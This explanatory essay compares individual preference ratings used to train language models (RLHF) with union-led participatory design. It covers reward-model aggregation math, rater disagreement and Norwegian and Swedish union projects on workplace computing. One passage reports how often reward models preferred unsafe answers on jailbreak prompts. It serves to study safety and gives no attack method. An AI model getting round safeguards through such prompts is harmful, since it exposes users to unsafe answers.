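# Collective and individual input into AI behaviour: lessons from union-led participatory design

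## What are the two ways of giving people a say in how a system behaves?

People outside the development team can have a say, individually or as a group, in how a system behaves. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question in many ways, and developers commonly decide which answers it should favour by asking many people, one at a time, which of two answers is better. In the 1970s and 1980s, members of Scandinavian trade unions studied computer systems together, with help from experts on their side, and the unions then bargained with employers over the systems' design and use.

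Either method could be used on a hospital ward. AI tools now write handover notes, the reports that a nurse leaves for the next shift. National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, a guide from a US nurses' union, warns that automatic note-taking can miss important details about a patient. Suppose the company behind such a tool wants better notes. It hires a nurse, shows her two notes about the same patient and asks which is better. She chooses the one that puts the medication changes at the top, and the next pair appears. She never hears what other nurses chose, and the screen gives her no way to say that a person should write the part about the patient's mood.

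Suppose instead that the nurses' union at one hospital sets up a group of eight members. The group meets every week for four months, compares the tool's notes with what the night staff knew, and asks a computer scientist why the tool drops certain details. It also looks beyond the notes, at how much time nurses spend on checking and who is responsible for errors. The union then takes a list of demands to management, and the two sides negotiate whether and how the hospital may use the tool.

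### Training a model on separate judgments

The nurse with the two notes is a rater, a person who compares or scores a model's outputs, usually alone and under instructions from the developer. The developer uses her choices for preference-based training, which adjusts a model to give the kinds of answers people said they preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that can already follow a request and has four steps.

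1. The developer gathers prompts, meaning questions or tasks of the kind that users send, and has the model write several answers to each.
2. Raters compare the answers. They may put them in order, or mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better".
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It gives any answer a single number, and training pushes the numbers of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.
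4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part in this step.

The developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process. Aggregation, which combines many people's separate judgments into one score, ranking or rule, happens in the third step. It works even if raters disagree and don't know that they do.

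*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. The reward model used about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors could not see where an answer would end up. The researchers acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly the contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values at large.

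The method has since become one part of a longer training process. According to Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI models now supply some of the comparisons that people used to make, in a proportion that the leading companies do not disclose. Those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and often buy it from specialist firms. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and seller first agree on long, detailed instructions, and the raters become involved after the questions have been written.

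### Studying a system and bargaining over it

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) puts mutual learning at the centre of this tradition. Designers learn how people currently do their work, and those people learn what the technology could do. The paper adds that the tradition tries to strengthen people as members of groups and communities as well as individually. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) distinguishes "participation", which is involvement in the work of development, from "influence", which is the power to make design decisions, so a nurse may attend every design meeting and still have no influence.

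A trade union is an organisation that represents its members in dealings with employers. In *Scandinavian Design*, Pelle Ehn, a researcher who worked on two of the union projects, contrasts unions with the informal solidarity of people who share a workplace. Workmates can shield one another from pressure, but they have no recognised power to change how the workplace runs. Unions had that power and mostly used it on wages and hours, where the aims were clear, the demands could be stated in numbers and the negotiations were short. This approach worked badly for computer systems. Members had only vague aims and needed technical knowledge as well as job experience, and design work went on for a long time with no obvious point at which to negotiate, so a union that wanted a say had to learn before it could bargain.

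A union bargains for a collective agreement, a contract with an employer or an employers' association that sets terms for all the workers it covers. Kraft and Bansler (1992) explain in *The Collective Resource Approach* that these private contracts formally have "the force of law" in Scandinavia. While a contract runs, it rules out strikes and lockouts on the matters agreed. A data agreement is a collective agreement that gives workers information about computer systems and a say in introducing them.

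American health unions have recently begun to negotiate comparable terms for AI. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) examines a 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the New York State Nurses Association and the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian agreed on a draft contract for over 4,000 nurses, which included safeguards on AI for the first time. Pat Kane, the union's executive director, describes a contract at another New York hospital that lets nurses review AI technology before the hospital introduces it. The union group in the handover example is invented, but real unions have taken steps similar to its last one.

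In the collective resource approach, the Scandinavian form of participatory design, a union builds its own knowledge of a technology and uses it to negotiate. The approach began in Norway, where the Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided in 1970 to start its own research on computer systems for planning and control. At first, researchers led the studies and local unions advised them, but the union side could not apply the findings to daily work. The local unions then picked the problems instead, and the researchers assisted them. Related projects followed in Sweden and Denmark.

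Kraft and Bansler still give the clearest account of the reasoning behind this approach, although they thought it had changed little in ordinary workplaces. Management runs the official project group and appoints its members. Union representatives who join can end up as "hostages", present for the decisions without affecting them. A union should therefore join only if it also runs a parallel group of its own members, often with outside consultants. This investigation group gives the union knowledge that does not come from management, makes its representatives harder to overpower in the official meetings, and prepares demands that the membership will back. Ehn's thesis, *Work-oriented design of computer artifacts*, likewise argues that participation in the design process is not sufficient to achieve democracy at work.

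### Five things that "collective" can mean

The lone rater and the union group differ in at least five ways, and people who recommend "collective input" may mean any of them.

Members of the union group deliberate by giving reasons and hearing other people's, and they may change their minds. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), a review of participation across several disciplines, reports that theorists of deliberation criticise polls and rankings for ignoring how people learn and revise their opinions.

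They also choose the questions. Delgado and colleagues separate "what is on the table" from the form of participation, because people who rank ready-made options can express a wish only if one of the options contains it. Some critics call a process that offers only such options "pseudo-participation". The choice of question can matter a great deal. When a union at a Swedish locomotive repair shop asked researchers to check the task timings in a new planning system, their discussions led them to ask instead whether the system would take the skill out of the work.

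The two approaches also differ in how much time and expert help participants get. The Norwegian groups met for two or three hours at least twice a week, did homework in between, and could call on consultants. A rater has the time the task allows and the guidance the developer supplies.

The remaining two respects are whether the group is a standing body and whether it can bargain. A union existed before the tool arrived, answers to its members, and can come back a year later to ask whether the hospital kept its word. It can also bargain, because it can offer or refuse something the employer wants. These two features often go together, but a patients' association may last for decades without any power to make a hospital negotiate.

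A convened group falls between the rater and the union. A researcher or developer recruits its members and chooses the questions they discuss, as in citizens' panels on AI. An organised group, such as a union, exists apart from the developer, chooses its own questions and can bargain.

| | Individual rater | Convened group | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberate | No | Yes | Yes |
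| They choose the questions | No | Rarely | Yes |
| They have time and expert help | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| They speak as a standing body | No | No | Yes |
| They can bargain | No | No | Yes |

These entries describe the usual case, but a developer can train raters at length, and a poor union may have no money for consultants. A right to bargain also doesn't amount to a veto. Ehn notes that under a 1977 Swedish law, an employer had to negotiate with the union before making major changes in production but kept the final decision if the talks failed.

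The rater and the organised group differ in every row of the table, so comparing them directly cannot show which difference produced a result. If union nurses find more faults in a tool than raters do, the cause may be their discussions or simply the four months of attention they gave it. Experiments with convened groups can vary the discussion and keep everything else constant, but they cannot show what bargaining adds, because the participants cannot bargain. Much of today's practice also leaves the lower rows untested. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers on participatory AI, interviewed 12 of their authors, and found that most projects consult people on particular details and leave the main design decisions to the developers.

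How people give input is separate from how well they know the work. A developer can hire experienced nurses as raters, and a convened group may include nobody who has worked on a ward. So a comparison of union nurses with raters from the general public would partly measure the effect of nursing experience.

The two methods also act at different points. A rater's choices help shape a model before its release, so they can affect every user, if only slightly. A collective agreement governs how one employer or one industry may use a tool. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that any community-based process could overcome the financial and scale barriers to training the largest general models, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. They look for participation mainly in the specialised systems that developers build on these models.

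### What groups might add, and why it might matter

Organised groups may bring out values, failure cases or tacit knowledge that pooled ratings miss, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Values are views about what a system ought to do. Nurses may hold that a handover note should record a patient's own account of the pain even when this makes the note longer. To show that a group adds something here, one would have to find that its members reach views that were absent from their separate answers, and that they were moved by reasons rather than pressure to conform. A failure case is a situation in which a system behaves wrongly or harmfully, such as when it produces a note that leaves out a patient's confusion at night. Failure cases are easier to count than values or tacit knowledge, since an outsider can often check whether the fault is real. Tacit knowledge is skill that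 a person can use or show but cannot fully put into words. An experienced nurse may sense from a note that a patient is getting worse but be unable to write down the rule she followed. She may use that skill to choose between two notes, but the developer does not learn from her choice what she noticed.

A group could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, eight nurses might meet and list dozens of new faults without changing their values.

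Better information is only part of the argument for participation. Bjerknes and Bratteteig list the three reasons people usually give for involving users in design. Participation improves the knowledge on which developers build a system. It also helps people form realistic expectations and reduces their resistance to change. Finally, it increases workplace democracy by giving members of an organisation the right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. Bjerknes and Bratteteig call the first two reasons practical and the third political.

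Evidence for one of these reasons is not evidence for the others. If nurses accept a tool more readily after months of meetings, the meetings may have improved the tool or only made it more familiar. The democratic reason does not depend on what the group discovers. If the union group found exactly the faults that separate raters had already found, the claim that groups notice more would fail in that case, but the nurses would have as strong a claim as before to a say over their own work.

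Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise the belief that a democratic process will by itself give a democratic result. They write that if an organisation is unwilling to introduce the changes that users and designers have worked out together, the process was "a pleasant experiment" for the participants, and the users have no more influence over their work than before.

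## What does a model learn from individual ratings, and what is lost?

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns two answers' scores into the chance that a rater will prefer one of them. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

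where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

To fit the model, the developer pools everyone's comparisons, normally leaving out who made each one. For each comparison, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a choice assigned 90% adds 0.11 to the total and one assigned 10% adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible. A real reward model computes its scores from the text of the question and the answer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

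### Why the majority's favourite can come second

Suppose raters compare three versions of the hospital's handover note, two at a time, and see each pair equally often. Note A is short. Note B is also short but marks the items that are in doubt. Note C is the full record. Of the raters, 55% rank A first, then B, then C, because they want something they can read in a minute. The other 45% rank B first, then C, then A, because a short note without warnings worries them most.

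A majority prefers A to B and A to C, by 55 to 45 in each case, and everyone prefers B to C. Each note's win rates add up to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for A, 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45 for B, and 0.45 + 0 = 0.45 for C, so the fitted model ranks B first.

No three scores can reproduce all of these results at once. The best compromise gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.53 and C a score of −0.99, and makes these predictions:

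| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first note | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Fitting the model balances errors across pairs until each note's predicted win rates add up to its observed total. B's predicted win rates are 63% against A and 82% against C, for a total of 1.45. A note with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the notes in the same order as the observed totals. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short general proof of this.

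The totals match those of the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives two points to the first of three options, one to the second and none to the last. A hundred of these raters would give A 110 points, B 145 and C 45. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard fit ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in ways that are not recorded in the model's input. Their theorem covers an ideal case with unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

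Whether B's win is a mistake is open to argument. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness of Borda-like fitting that it can fail to pick an option that beats every rival head to head. But nobody ranks B last, and a ward that needs one format for everyone could sensibly choose it. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, at some risk of bland answers. However, the rule came with the formula, and nobody on the ward chose it.

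Small decisions about the data can also change the winner. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority choice, as many companies do, the fit ranks notes by how many of these contests they win, and A comes first with two wins. A also comes first if the data include no comparisons of B with C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also shows that the result can depend on which comparisons the developer collects. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit does agree with pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. OpenAI usually did this for InstructGPT, although the "majority" on each pair is then one contractor's choice.

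These effects all come from averaging. Information is also lost because the developer chooses the options and instructions, because raters give no reasons, and because of who the raters are.

### Losses from averaging

A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how much it mattered to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. On the ward, the data would look the same whether the 45% who put A last mildly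 prefer more detail or fear a fatal omission.

Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of answers. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even though the researchers left out pairs on which people had only slight preferences. In samples the researchers read by hand, the length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements respectively, and errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed, so the scores did not show that people differed.

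Averaging by Borda count also rewards tactical answers. If the 55% who like A falsely reported that they preferred C to B, A would win with 1.10, ahead of C with 1.00 and B with 0.90. Members of an organisation could coordinate their answers in this way, which strangers who rate alone could hardly do.

### Losses from the developer's options and instructions

Another note, D, names the person who must follow up each open task. No rater saw D, so the comparisons among A, B and C don't show whether nurses want names. The reward model would still score D based on its resemblance to notes that raters judged. D could score badly for being a little longer than A, even if it were every nurse's first choice.

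Such gaps are common because language models usually write the options people rate, and their answers are similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely across these values in every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of these sets included one that leaned towards tradition.

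Collecting answers from several companies' models adds less variety than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a small one around time as a weaver.

Near-copies can also distort the scores. If the developer adds a reworded version of C to the notes, B's lead over A in summed win rates grows from 0.35 to 0.80, although no rater has changed her mind. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that a developer can merge exact copies before fitting, but that answers differing by a synonym or a small change in grammar are harder to handle.

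Instructions determine what counts as a good choice and whose choices the developer keeps. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, while Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, supplying evidence about facts or community standards, or exercising some authority as representatives of the public. Rejecting people who disagree with the designers makes sense in the first role but defeats the purpose if the raters are there to represent a community. Many instructions leave raters unsure which role they have, so a nurse asked to choose the "helpful" note could reasonably answer for herself, for her ward or for the company.

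### Missing reasons and unstable choices

A rater who prefers response B to response A may value how B marks doubtful items or may just like its layout, and her rating is the same either way. Her choice may draw on tacit knowledge, but the developer has to guess which feature led to it.

People may not rate similar things consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for very similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 35.7% of 673 pairs. The second figure overstates the inconsistency because some of those requests differed in meaning. When only the wording differed, about 29% of the scores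 were more than 15 points apart. One person in PRISM scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, but a greeting gives a rater little to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test, using answers to questions that people had asked ChatGPT themselves. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

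Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a large pool of ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed training labels at random and measured the average gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved only when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest gaps did far more damage than random reversals, and people waver most on close calls. Some inconsistencies are also not random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

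### Losses from who the raters are

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) notes that most preference datasets come from English-speaking, Western and educated people. Outsiders can seldom check this for a particular product. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the developers of major models almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the average more precise but no more representative. For example, if none of them had taken over a ward at night, the ratings would still lack that experience.

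A model can match overall preferences well and still be wrong about every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example, adapted here to a ward. Suppose the ward has equal numbers of day and night nurses, and 80% of the day nurses but only 20% of the night nurses want the shorter note. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that half of all the nurses want it.

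### What separate ratings do well

Despite these limits, ratings provide useful information for their price. Participants in the memory study earned $14 an hour for a task that took about half an hour. Each provided about nine usable comparisons, at a cost of well under a dollar per comparison. If the eight nurses in the union group met for two hours a week over four months, they would spend a total of about 270 hours in meetings. At the memory study's pace, participants would make about 5,000 comparisons in that time, which could cover many more kinds of patient than eight people could discuss.

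Raters who work alone judge independently, so a confident colleague cannot persuade them and their mistakes are more likely to cancel out. Developers lose some of this advantage when they let raters discuss hard cases. Working alone can also protect privacy. A nurse can give a low rating to the format her manager likes without anyone on the ward knowing, provided the developer does not share her answers with the hospital.

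### Keeping every rater's label

The easiest way to preserve more information is to publish each rater's label instead of a single merged verdict, as Xu and colleagues urge developers to do and the makers of HelpSteer2 later did. A developer can then train a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. The distributional models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built were better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of answers that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on.

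Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the range can be used to improve safety. In their dataset, some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the unsafe answer in 25.1% of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its range preferred the unsafe answer in 13.4% of the tests, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

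This recovers some of the information lost in averaging. The developer of the handover tool would see the 55 to 45 split and could decide openly what to do about it. The labels would still contain nothing about D, the raters' reasons or people who never rated.

### Modelling groups and persons

A developer can go further and fit separate scores for different kinds of rater, but this takes more data than a pool of anonymous choices between two answers. If half the raters rank three notes A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart from paired choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that paired choices cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

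The task is easier when the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. Coyne describes "jury learning", a method from 2022 that predicts how each rater would judge an item and lets the developer choose which groups count and in what proportions. In preliminary experiments in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), separate reward models also suited their groups better. Such methods address averaging. They can also correct an unbalanced pool, for example by giving night nurses more weight, but only if some night nurses took part.

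Gârbacea wants models to learn each person's preferences, within safety limits that apply to everyone, because an average user may resemble nobody. She accepts that this could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate. So far, there is only weak evidence that models can learn individual preferences from ordinary ratings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the best existing reward models reached 75.94% accuracy on individual users' preferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 (1 would be perfect agreement) with human ratings of personalised answers.

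*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model into a part that everyone shares and a part for each person. The researchers tested this method on PRISM and on 200 people from a larger dataset, who had made a median of about 225 comparisons each. In the larger dataset, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shared part predicted the choices of new people about as well as those of people in its training data. The method did detect strong artificial preferences that the researchers added, so real personal tastes may be weak, unstable or of a form that the method misses. The developers of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, told Eldagla and colleagues that a software bug had affected its higher published accuracies.

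Personal models also work poorly for shared documents. One nurse leaves the handover note and several others act on it, so the ward has to agree on its contents even if the tool can predict each reader's preferences.

### Offering more varied answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues addressed the narrow choice of options by asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a tradition-minded answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then trained models towards particular values on the old and the new kinds of answers. Models trained on the old kind beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the new kind won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge, rather than human raters, picked the preferred answers for this training and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied options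 but not how much users would notice.

The researchers used the technique to build Community Alignment, the larger dataset that Eldagla and colleagues drew on. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. In each conversation, they chose among four answers over two to four turns, and they always wrote their own requests after the first turn. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. Raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons.

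The dataset therefore addresses all four kinds of loss to some degree, but mainly the narrow range of options. It still might not have produced note D, because a model prompted for diverse values might vary the tone of a handover note or the weight given to the family's wishes without saying who has to ring the pharmacy.

### Asking for comments

Free-text feedback is the only one of these repairs that lets a rater propose something that wasn't shown on the screen. A nurse could write that both notes leave out who will follow up the blood test, and the developer could then create D and show it to others. The developer can also learn from comments which feature of B led the rater to choose it.

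People's explanations of their own choices are unreliable, however. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers, and in 200 cases the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many went on to justify the answer they had rejected. One participant rejected a passage that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, then praised it after the swap for its "specific and accurate information".

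Wu's result gives more reason to doubt comments that explain a choice than comments that point out a fault. If a nurse writes that a note names nobody for the blood test, the developer can check the note, whatever her real reason for choosing it. Someone still has to turn her remark into new answers to compare or a written rule for training. She also has to notice the omission by herself, in the minute or two the task allows, when both notes in front of her leave out the name.

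## How did the Scandinavian union projects work, and what did they find?

In 1972, members of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began to investigate problems they chose themselves. The union adopted this method only after a more conventional research plan had failed. The members had months of regular meetings, whereas a rater has a minute or two for each comparison.

### From a research plan to investigation groups

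The project grew out of lectures that Kristen Nygaard gave at the Norwegian unions' training school from 1967. Nygaard worked at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute, where he had designed the programming language Simula with Ole-Johan Dahl. He did not want such tools to serve only owners and employers. Meanwhile, local unions were asking the national union about numerically controlled machines, which shape metal by following a program. Both the national union and its local branches were unsure how the new technology would affect their members' work, according to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009).

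The union's 1970 congress resolved to resist systems that treat people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". The union would carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. It applied to the national research council for money to build knowledge at least equal to the employers'. The committee handling the application met on the premises of the industry's employers' organisation. That organisation disliked the "radical researchers" at Nygaard's institute and tried to move the project to a technical institute in Trondheim, but the union's leaders refused. Work began in January 1971. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe the project as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers taking part.

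Two researchers and two national union staff members formed the project group. They planned to study two or three computer systems for planning and control, survey the union's goals, derive demands from the survey, and assess what the union needed to learn. Local unions at four workplaces would serve as reference groups. Ehn explains that this plan copied the research that managers and their consultants used. Managers had clear goals and had discussed for decades how to apply such findings. The unions had hardly discussed computer systems, so their members might not yet have goals for a survey to collect.

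The project group wrote several documents in the spring of 1971, but Nygaard noticed that the local representatives could not see what to do with them. He feared that the reports would sit unread on the shelves of the shop stewards, the representatives whom union members elect at each workplace. That autumn the steering committee redefined a result as any action by the national or local union that used the project's support and aimed to give members more influence over data processing and control at work. Reports would count only if they led to such action. The definition suited a union that wanted to bargain, but it did not require findings to be correct.

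The project group then wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing, finished in May 1972. From that summer, the local unions ran investigation groups with the researchers' help. Each group began with a practical problem that every worker recognised, and its members studied planning methods or computing when they needed them to make progress. Between meetings they drafted proposals and tried out ideas on their workmates. Someone who attended two two-hour meetings a week for nine months would have spent about 150 hours in them.

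The four local unions produced different kinds of work. At Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, members wrote an action programme on company policy. At the arms manufacturer Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, they evaluated a new control system, and at the electrical company NEBB in Oslo, they examined the organisation, its control systems and working conditions. Members at the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes studied how the company had planned a new production building. Ehn also mentions proposals for reorganising a main assembly line. About 120 people had helped to produce eight reports by the time the project ended in spring 1973. Much of the content concerned how the workplace was run, including its use of computers.

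### Data agreements and data shop stewards

The first data agreement came from Viking-Askim, a company outside the four. Management wanted a new system to control car tyre production, and the local union asked Nygaard for help in the talks. The agreement gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using data systems.

Sources disagree about when the two sides signed the agreement. Bjerknes and Bratteteig give 1973, Ehn gives the beginning of 1974, and Elgsaas and Hegna give 1974, less than a year before the national agreement of April 1975. The year 1974 is more likely, because two of the three accounts support it and Elgsaas sat on the metalworkers' steering committee. Ehn's date does not quite fit Elgsaas and Hegna's account, however, since an agreement from the beginning of 1974 would have been more than a year old by April 1975.

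The national agreement bound the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO) and the employers' federation. LO's *Hovedavtalen 1978—81* (1978) contains the 1978 revision, with the confederation's commentary. The agreement covers computer systems for planning and carrying out work, and systems that store data about employees. Companies must consider social effects, including changes in staffing and in contact between people, as well as technical and economic ones. They must inform shop stewards in language that non-specialists can understand.

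Employees may also choose a special representative for computer matters, who became known as a data shop steward. This representative is in addition to the usual number of stewards and may see all documentation on the programs and equipment that the agreement covers. The company must ensure that the data shop steward gets the necessary computer training. The agreement also recommends involving employees directly affected by a project, and provides for time to do this work and compensation for lost earnings. Either side can ask for a local agreement and take the matter to the national organisations if the talks fail. According to training material from the Norwegian union Fellesforbundet, a later version lets employees consult outside experts at the company's expense unless the parties agree otherwise.

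These were rights to be informed and heard, without a veto. Under the text, shop stewards must be able to give their views before the company puts its decisions into effect. LO's commentary sets a stricter requirement, that they must be informed before the company makes any important decision. If a steward heard about a system after management had bought it but before anyone had switched it on, the information would be in time under the text but too late under the commentary.

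In 1977 the Norwegian parliament wrote similar rights into section 12 of the Working Environment Act. The section requires every enterprise in the country to inform and train workers and their representatives, and to involve them in designing all systems for planning and control, with or without computers. Elgsaas and Hegna call the section a direct result of the metalworkers' project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace the revised act to earlier projects that unions and employers had run together. Both may have contributed, and the governing Labour Party also had close ties to LO.

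### The locomotive repair shop at Örebro

The Swedish DEMOS project ran from 1975 to 1979 with support from the national trade union confederation. Its researchers came from computer science, sociology, economics and engineering, and they worked with local unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn describes the repair shop in the most detail.

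In 1974 the State Railway told the union it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR in its workshops. The union at Örebro had recently won the abolition of piecework, which pays people by the amount they produce. Management hoped the system would help it redesign the workplace and automatically issue work orders and instructions.

Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative, which interviewed the repair workers about how they did their jobs. The groups then broke each job into small steps and combined the descriptions with a database of standard times from several large companies. ISA-KLAR used this information to produce instructions specifying the order of the steps, the time for each and the tools to use. In one sequence, the worker had to fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove a cotter pin, remove a washer and bolt,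 and repeat this for the other bolts.

After two years, the union was dissatisfied with its lack of influence and information and turned to the DEMOS researchers. In March 1976 it set up an investigation group of 14 people. The union wanted the researchers only as "data experts" to check the timings, but their discussions moved on to the loss of skill, and they widened the study to all of production planning.

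The change of question is the most striking part of the case, but it is unclear who was responsible for it. Ehn does not report who first raised the issue of skill. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, DEMOS started from the assumptions that computers help to deskill workers and that workers and employers have an unresolvable conflict. The researchers may therefore have brought the new question with them. If so, the union got a better question from its experts, and its members only tested and adopted it in their discussions.

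The group finished its basic investigation in June 1977. Its first report described the existing work and its strengths and weaknesses. Fixed monthly wages had improved solidarity, job satisfaction and the quality of repairs. But planning was poor, engines came through at an uneven rate, and people spent too much time looking for tools and spare parts. The buildings were draughty, and some jobs forced workers into positions that damaged their health.

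Another group studied planning, control and computers. Its members compared their own work with the principles of Taylorism, in which managers plan the work and workers carry out narrow, specified tasks. The group used this material to start wider discussions and get the views of as many members as possible.

The union then asked management's project groups to solve the problems with planning, materials and work organisation before anyone discussed timing by computer. Management and its consultants instead went on developing ISA-KLAR through technical discussions, and the question of how the shops should plan their work in future never reached the agenda. The investigation group concluded that work on the system had to stop until the two sides had an agreement on its design and use. The national union backed this demand.

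Management officially accepted it and appointed two new groups to develop and test a way of planning, one for railway truck components and one for certain engines. Each had two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. The union chose the workers from its own investigation, and in practice they did the design work. They proposed that every repair worker should learn all the tasks, from taking a unit apart to final installation, and that the teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor changes. The repair workers said this showed the shop could run well without ISA-KLAR. Ehn gives no figures on repair times or costs that would confirm or refute this.

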